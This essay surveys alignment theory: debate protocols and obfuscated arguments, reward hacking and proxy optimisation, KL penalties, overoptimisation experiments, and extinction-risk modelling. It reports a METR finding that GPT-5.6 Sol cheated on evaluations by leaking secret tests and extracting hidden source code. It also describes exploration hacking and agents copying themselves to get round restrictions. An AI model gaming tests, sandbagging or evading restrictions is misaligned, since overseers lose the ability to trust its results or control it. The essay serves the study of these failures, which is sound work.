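Nayebi looked for a short list of objectives because he had already proved that agreeing on a long one takes a lot of communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, exchange messages, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

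A simple case shows why agreement requires a minimum amount of communication. Suppose Alice knows a number between 0 and 1, and Bob has to estimate it to within ε. If she sends him k bits, he can form at most 2ᵏ different estimates, one for each possible message. Each estimate is close enough for a range of numbers 2ε wide. If ε is 0.01, he needs at least 50 estimates to cover the whole interval, which takes 6 bits. For M unrelated numbers, Alice has to send about M times as much.

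Nayebi's general theorem is that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every communication method needs at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so the last column below shows how the bound grows, not the number of bits.

| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Error (ε) | M N² log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 27 |
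| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 133 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 1,329 |

Requiring more accuracy raises the bound only a little, but adding agents raises it a lot. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, though Nayebi calls encoding all human values "inherently intractable". It becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents grows exponentially, for example if almost every state needs its own objective.

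Nayebi proves a stronger bound, on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), for a narrower class of protocols, where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. The agents must first construct shared starting beliefs by a particular method, and no single bit may change the relative odds of two states by more than a fixed factor β. For this bound he does give the constant, 1/log β. The number of states, D, can be very large, since 20 yes-or-no features give about a million states. With one objective (M = 1), two agents (N = 2), ν = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 29 for 8 states and about 2.1 million for 2²⁰ states.

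Without the limit on β, someone who knows which of the million states is the true one could name it in 20 bits, and both agents would then know every score exactly. The limit excludes that message because the message rules out all the other states at once. Nayebi defends the limit by arguing that real agents usually change their minds gradually.

Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always agree after at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term comes from their different starting beliefs. In an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), he cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

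### Is agreement harder in practice?

Nayebi's ideal agents have unlimited computing power, communicate without noise and never mislead each other. He uses the argument from relaxation to conclude that if agreement is hard for them, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems.

But his setting is harder than reality in one respect, because the proofs use the worst possible objectives and beliefs. If 1,000 objectives were all weighted averages of the same five concerns, and everyone knew the weights, the agents would only have to agree on five numbers, one for each concern, to agree on all 1,000 objectives. Human values probably have some shared structure like this, though nobody knows how much.

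Agreement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI system that disagrees with its user about many things can be safe if it waits for permission before acting, and two agents can agree that a harmful plan is excellent. Nayebi points out that an objective could instead record which action is best. The agents would then have to agree only on what to do, but they could still agree on a bad action.

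For agents with limited computing power, he gives an example in which two agents with shared starting beliefs have to agree within 0.5 on one objective and may fail half the time. His upper bound on the number of steps they take has about 19 trillion digits. The bound is for one algorithm, in which the agents simulate each other by random sampling and must be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners, so it doesn't rule out a faster algorithm.

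Nayebi proves a lower bound for algorithms of this type. If the agents' beliefs differ only about an event with probability around e⁻ᴰ, they need on the order of eᴰ random samples to discover the difference. For D = 20, eᴰ is about 485 million. Agents who could ask directly about the rare event would not need so many samples, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

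### Debate between unlimited AI systems

A supervisor who only judges an argument doesn't need to reach agreement with an AI system on everything. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question, a person decides which wins, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

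Shannon's exhaustive search would test the claim that White can force a win from some chess position by examining every line of play. In a debate over the same claim, two systems play out a single game from that position, one as White and the other as Black. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate.

Debates of this kind can settle any question about whether one side has a winning line of argument, as long as the debate is fairly short and the judge can quickly check how it ended. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that these questions make up the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems a judge could solve alone in a practical amount of time.

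The judge also reads very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits in total.

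There is an almost matching lower bound. The judge can use each bit to decide which one to read next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ different paths to follow, and at most about 2^ℓ bits can ever affect the verdict. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, which is about 20 when n is a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the upper bound by showing that the judge never needs to read more than on the order of log n bits for any problem that efficient debate can decide.

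These results count bits, whereas a person might find the one disputed step hard to judge. They also assume that both debaters are all-powerful.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Unlimited computing power helps an honest debater find flaws, so a positive result that relies on it may not hold for real systems. Beth Barnes and Christiano described such a failure in 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a claim into parts so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this also happened in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

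Their example uses a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know this. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. He can only guess, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. If the smaller factor has 300 digits, it takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

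The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says an argument has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. Alice can't write out the false argument about x because it would contain more divisions than she could carry out, but the calculations in the Miller–Rabin test are short enough to write out.

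This solves the problem by covering only questions that have a complete argument that people can judge and that is short enough to write down. To defend a large piece of software, Alice would have to document why every part of it works and answer every plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the part in dispute, was attractive because it avoided this work.

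### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors then returned to recursive debate and gave Bob an easier task. In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw himself. Alice has to identify an estimate that is too high or too low.

In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one, which is consistent with his certainty that x is not prime. Alice then picks a range to examine further. She will probably pick one without a factor, where Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. Her reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains little.

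The theorem has separate guarantees for an honest Alice and a dishonest one. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most t changes the conclusion with probability at most ρt. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on all of 100 steps being correct, ρ is 100, because one error placed at random affects each step with a probability of 1% but always changes the conclusion.

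If the debate has d levels, an honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most

P(Alice is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error. She therefore does best by answering correctly. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so Bob can defeat false arguments even if they are unstable. The disadvantage is that Alice may also lose when she has a true but unstable argument.

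Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may reach the wrong verdict on some. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but training might not find him.

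The first version of the main theorem contained an error. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which a July 2026 revision replaced with the overall probability of each subclaim.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits by letting Bob object that an argument is too fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. She loses at once if the argument's sensitivity (equivalent to ρ in the previous protocol) exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues from there. He calculates the probabilities for his choice from the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

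Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, which needs a majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of these at random. If she instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper would be enough to overturn her argument, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only 1 in 50. With a limit of 4, the protocol accepts the first argument and rejects the second.

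If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 1 in 64, so the chance that he misses a false claim in all of 300 debates is less than 1%. Each debate ends with one question to the human judge, so 300 debates take 300 questions. If there were 99 subclaims at each level, checking all of them would take nearly a million.

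Under the new protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The new protocol, which Brown-Cohen helped design, covers the same class of problems without one.

A true claim may lack a suitable argument. Alice's argument about the ten ranges is unsuitable even if x is prime, because a mistake in any one range would overturn it. Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way. The prover-estimator paper suggests requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

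### Why fewer questions are not enough

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. They consider a checker who sees Alice's whole argument, has an honest Bob's help, and may ask the judge m questions about the claims at the bottom level. If the argument has sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, reversing the judge's answers to some set of those claims would reverse the conclusion, but the checker asks about even one claim in that set with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

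Suppose two judges disagree only about those claims. Unless the checker happens to ask about one of the claims, it gets the same answers from both judges and reaches the same verdict, although the correct verdicts are opposite. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time must ask at least 52 questions. The protocol achieves this accuracy with 147 questions.

The proof treats the judge's answers as unrelated, since it can reverse some and leave the rest unchanged. Real judgements are connected, so someone who rejects one study because of a faulty measuring instrument will probably reject others that used it. A protocol that exploited such connections could avoid this bound, just as shared structure in human values could avoid Nayebi's bound. Li and colleagues note that classical methods become much stronger when they can use the internal workings of a calculation.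 They find it implausible that anyone could fully use the internal workings of human judgement, but suggest that weaker assumptions about human judgement might help.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for a method that needs only one AI system. Debate assumes that two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, which they consider potentially unrealistic. A known theorem shows that one untrusted system can prove any true PSPACE statement to a verifier with little computing power. But the method requires a complete mathematical description of the calculation, which nobody has if the calculation includes asking people for their judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method works for all calculations that include human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer, the verifier has to check every answer.

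Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the result to be robust. Suppose changing up to 5% of the human answers can never change the result. A system that reports a false result must then have falsified more than 5% of the answers, and 90 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The full method also has to prevent the system from changing the questions, because some of them depend on earlier answers. Robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, so the argument must still tolerate a few mistakes even with one system instead of two.

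### Debaters who have to learn from the judge

In most of this theory, the debaters know how the judge decides, but during training they have to find this out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who face a series of questions. For each one, they predict the answer, hold a debate and learn only the verdict.

In some constructed cases, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters would learn after only a fixed number of mistakes. This is a problem for a method based on competition, but the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

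They also found that wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant c above 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with c mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force on the order of ck mistakes. For example, when c is 10, a judge who gives 20 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The learner's error rate therefore eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never do so.

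### What a safety case leaves to experiment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one for debate in 2025. As UK AISI summarises it in its alignment team's research agenda, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
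2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorems about debate protocols mainly support the second claim, and only under assumptions about the judge and the arguments. UK AISI wants experiments that test whether real arguments are stable by making small changes and seeing whether the conclusions change. It also wants to know how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped some limited language-model judges assess other models' answers more accurately. They also cite large-scale training in mathematics that used a similar method, in which one model criticised proofs and another criticised the criticisms.

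The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a system avoids giving its best answers so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI suggests a test that trains one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it was probably already playing about as well as it could. The third and fourth claims are difficult because a guarantee of 99% correct answers still allows 10,000 errors in a million. Learning theory usually treats such errors as random, but a capable system might choose where to make them. UK AISI says developers could average over many outputs so that no single answer decides the outcome, but high-stakes uses need something more robust.

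Another assumption is that pieces of evidence are independent. If all 66 papers in Alice's majority used the same faulty dataset, one mistake would overturn them all, and her argument would be much more fragile than it looked. AISI therefore asks how people can tell whether evidence is independent. It warns that human biases are also correlated, both over time and between judges, so asking more people may not correct them. One idea is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, and have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors in that fraction could change the answer.

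In several of its open questions, AISI asks for further impossibility results. The computation Bob needs in prover-estimator debate depends on the number of levels, the number of subclaims, the stability and the permitted error. AISI invites researchers to remove one of these factors or prove that the bound is tight. It also asks for problems that people want AI systems to solve but where supervision by a weaker verifier provably can't guarantee safety.

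AISI suspects that constructing Bob from the true answers unavoidably takes exponential time. If someone proves that this is true in general, developers could still look for natural assumptions that allow a faster method, and AISI has asked for these too. Without such assumptions, developers would have to rely on ordinary training to produce a good enough Bob, and on experiments to show that the training had worked.

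## Optimising an imperfect goal: how the verdict changes with the model

Debate, like most training methods, gives an AI system a score and adjusts the system to raise that score. The score is a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. In one racing game, an AI system got a high score by driving its boat in circles to collect power-ups, without ever finishing the course. AISI lists a misspecified reward among the reasons a system might do well in training and still act unsafely. Theorists have reached very different conclusions about whether a system can safely optimise an imperfect proxy, largely because their models include different things.

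### Proxies that never reverse the right order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared how a proxy and the true reward rank an agent's policies. They call the proxy hackable if there are two policies, a and b, for which

J_proxy(a) > J_proxy(b) and J_true(a) < J_true(b),

where J is the average total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises it never lowers the true reward. Two kinds of proxy pass this test for uninteresting reasons. A constant proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent one ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

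Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any gain on this proxy is at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward can't fall when the proxy rises.

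If the robot can also act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable, although neither reward function has changed. Cleaning the attic with probability ½ has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, whereas cleaning the kitchen for certain has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions form an unhackable pair only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. The proof is simplest when the agent can pick one of two policies at random at the start and stick to it:

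1. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best on both scales and another is worst on both. For the robot, these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing.
2. By mixing the two, the agent can reach any point between the bottom and the top, and it reaches the same relative height on both scales.
3. Suppose another policy has different heights on the two scales. Cleaning only the kitchen, for example, is a third of the way up the true scale and at the bottom of the two-room proxy's scale.
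4. A mixture with a height between those two, such as one sixth, scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The pair is therefore hackable.

An unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does, which makes the two equivalent. A different proof covers agents whose choices depend only on the current state. That proof also applies if the designer considers only policies with near-maximal scores on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies.

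For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-constant, non-equivalent proxy is always unhackable. To construct it, they gradually change the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of two policies, and stop where the two tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this theorem, which fails when there are only two policies. In that case, a proxy that ranks them in the right order is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks them in the wrong order is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is constant. The theorem therefore needs policies that differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each state.

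The same paper considers an agent with the right reward but an imperfect model of the world. Mistakes of this kind are also essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and here a finite set doesn't guarantee an interesting exception. But if people tolerate small losses, the agent can plan safely up to a certain horizon.

The definition of "unhackable" is very strict. Suppose a proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. It is hackable because cleaning the attic with probability 0.995 scores higher than cleaning the kitchen for certain, although the true reward falls by 0.005. No increase in this proxy can lower the true reward by more than 0.01, but the definition treats this proxy the same as one that ignores the kitchen altogether. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues for one that sets a threshold for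 how far the true reward must fall. Of the three conditions for applying an impossibility result, the theorem most clearly fails the one about requirements, since people usually accept a little error.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking, because training may never reach the bad policies. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five. Designers can also aim for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy. This covers what many developers care about most, whether optimisation has made things worse.

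### Omitted goals that compete for resources

A robot whose proxy covers only the attic might still clean the kitchen, since nothing in the example forces it to choose between them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adds scarcity with a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, the robot's proxy includes only some of them, and a constraint limits how high all the attributes can be at once. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

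Their example is a system that recommends content. People want the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being to be as high as possible, but the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose, for illustration, that the system starts with high diversity and well-being and that no attribute can fall below 0:

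| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can be much worse than this. Their main condition is, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit relative to the resources it uses. Under this condition, optimising a fixed proxy to the limit will push utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, the floor of 0 prevents this.

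This theorem is stronger than the one about hackable proxies in one respect, because it applies whatever path the robot takes. However, it describes optimisation carried to the limit, and a recommender that stopped partway would have done some good.

People can also change the proxy while the robot is running, but this doesn't help if the robot may behave in the worst possible way. The robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as gains on the proxy require.

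With an efficient robot, people should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from increasing an attribute divided by how much of the limited resource the increase uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for the others, so the proxy includes the right two. As long as the robot stays close to the current state, any gain on the proxy also raises true utility. People then recalculate the sensitivities and either choose a new proxy or stop the robot. At the partway point all four sensitivities are equal, and true utility is at its maximum.

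Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, lets them change its goal, and can hold every omitted attribute constant between updates. The requirement that it let people change its goal brings back the problem of corrigibility.

This solution's weak point is how much it requires people to know. The designers left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure, but to update the proxy they must observe it and judge how much it matters. Regular updates can correct an outdated proxy, but only for things someone has noticed.

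### Staying close to the original model

Developers of language models often limit optimisation with a penalty. They train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to score well on it without moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and P(x) is the probability after training. The divergence is large if the new model often gives responses that the original almost never gave.

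Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than every decaying exponential, including slow ones like e^(−t/100). Otherwise it is light-tailed.

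Suppose the new model gives responses with errors above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the original. However large t is, these responses add about 10 or more to the average proxy reward. The divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(1/q), where q is the probability that the original model gave such a response. If q is e^(−t), the logarithm is t, so the divergence stays near 10. If q is 1/t³, the logarithm grows so slowly that the divergence shrinks towards zero:

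| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Divergence, light tail (q = e^(−t)) | Divergence, heavy tail (q = 1/t³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore achieve any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" here means only that optimisation brings no true benefit. In the last row, only one response in 100,000 is unusual, so random tests would seldom reveal the problem, just as they would seldom reveal the rare events in Nayebi's argument about oversight.

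The verdict can be the opposite when errors are light-tailed. If true utility V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), which increases with both true utility and error. For example, if V and X have normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, the average of V becomes 1/β and the average error becomes 4/β. True utility makes up only a fifth of the gain in U, but it keeps growing as β falls.

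Independence is essential here. Suppose V has the same distribution, but the reward model makes errors, again with variance 4, only on responses whose true utility is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre responses with large errors, so keeping only the top scorers can't raise average true utility much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

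To find out which case applies in practice, they sampled the scores of two open reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one model scored unusually highly. If a language model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Such a search covers a tiny part of the space, so it can't exclude heavy tails elsewhere.

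Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap can create a new error, because an agent that trades shares would have no incentive to limit a loss once it exceeded the cap. Even without a cap, the theorem shows only that the penalty allows bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

### What experiments found as optimisation increased

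Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured the effect of a KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence.

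The curve they fitted for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain is largest when log d = α/β − 1 and is back to zero when log d = α/β. So if developers let the divergence grow to about 7.4 times its value at the peak, they lose everything they gained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model.

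Each fall in the gold score while the proxy score rises is hacking as Skalse and colleagues defined it. The pattern also looks like the rise and fall in the recommender example, but nobody measured whether attributes were competing for resources, so the experiments don't confirm that competition caused the decline. They bear most directly on the light-tail theorem. If the errors had been light-tailed and independent, the gold score should not have declined, so at least one of those assumptions was probably false. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent, because responses that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. They also say that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

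Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses are relevant to any one prompt. People compare M pairs of responses. With a divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

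σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If σ and p are both 1, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The accompanying practical advice is to let the divergence grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the amount of feedback. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, curves of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

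In the same model, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy for which too much optimisation is merely useless, because the gain levels off and stays there. They describe a similar model by Marklund and colleagues, also from 2026, in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes very probably performs catastrophically. Whether too much optimisation is wasteful or disastrous can therefore depend on which of several similar models a theorist chooses.

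### A test score that depends on how people count cheating

More recent evidence comes from a much more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on it in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

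METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same test software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discards those runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

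METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The longer estimates are especially doubtful because, as The Decoder reports, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

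Passing the tests is a proxy for doing the task as intended. A run that passes by cheating scores higher than an honest attempt that narrowly fails, though people would often prefer the honest attempt. The theorem about hackable proxies guarantees that such pairs exist for almost any proxy, and METR reports that a capable model finds them in practice.

The heavy-tail theorem can't explain the cheating, because a run either passes or fails, so its score has an upper limit. Capping a reward prevents the failure in that theorem but not ordinary cheating. The report also doesn't test the theorem about scarce resources or show which training rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat.

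When METR marks cheating as failure, it in effect corrects the proxy after seeing how the model exploited it, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The correction covers only the cheating that METR detects. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

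### What a model of extinction would have to include

None of these models or experiments includes human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what a model would need in order to test the hypothesis that almost any goal leads to extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument they examine has four steps:

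1. People will specify their values imperfectly.
2. An imperfect goal gives a powerful agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and environment.
4. Restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough. It could act through other people, copy itself, break the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

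They explain their method with a rocket. If someone claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test the claim, however accurate it is otherwise. In the same way, they derive conditions that any informative model of the extinction argument must meet:

- Its designers chose it mainly because they were trying to represent the real phenomenon reasonably accurately.
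- The things people care about, such as humans and happiness, are not basic elements of the model. A model with one action called "help" and another called "harm" fails.
- The agent can modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- At least one way round restrictions exists. The environment contains other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, the agent can copy itself, all restrictions are physical parts of the environment, or the environment has features unknown to the designer.

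For a rigorous theoretical analysis, they add a sixth condition, that excellent experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove them near-optimal.

The models earlier in this section fail several of these conditions. Cleaning the kitchen is a basic action for the robot, and community well-being is simply a number in the recommender example. In the version with updates, the off switch always works because it is outside the world the robot can change.

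The real world meets every condition except the sixth. Small toy problems and some kinds of poker meet the sixth but lack most of the others. Kovarik and colleagues think that each condition adds complexity. If "human" is not a basic element, the model must include the smaller parts that make up a human. If the agent can dismantle anything, the model needs many more states, and a world with just 100 parts, each either intact or dismantled, has about 10³⁰. If the environment may contain surprises, the analysis has to allow for them. Experiments might not help, because direct evidence could require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it is real.

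This conclusion is a conjecture. The argument for it doesn't include a proof that every model meeting the first five conditions is too complex to analyse, and the sixth condition requires more than some proofs need. Shannon showed that Black can't force a win in a version of chess that allows passing, and he didn't have to find a near-optimal strategy for either player. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, without calculating any of the paths, that every path to the limit ends badly. Someone might similarly prove that all near-optimal strategies share some dangerous or harmless feature.

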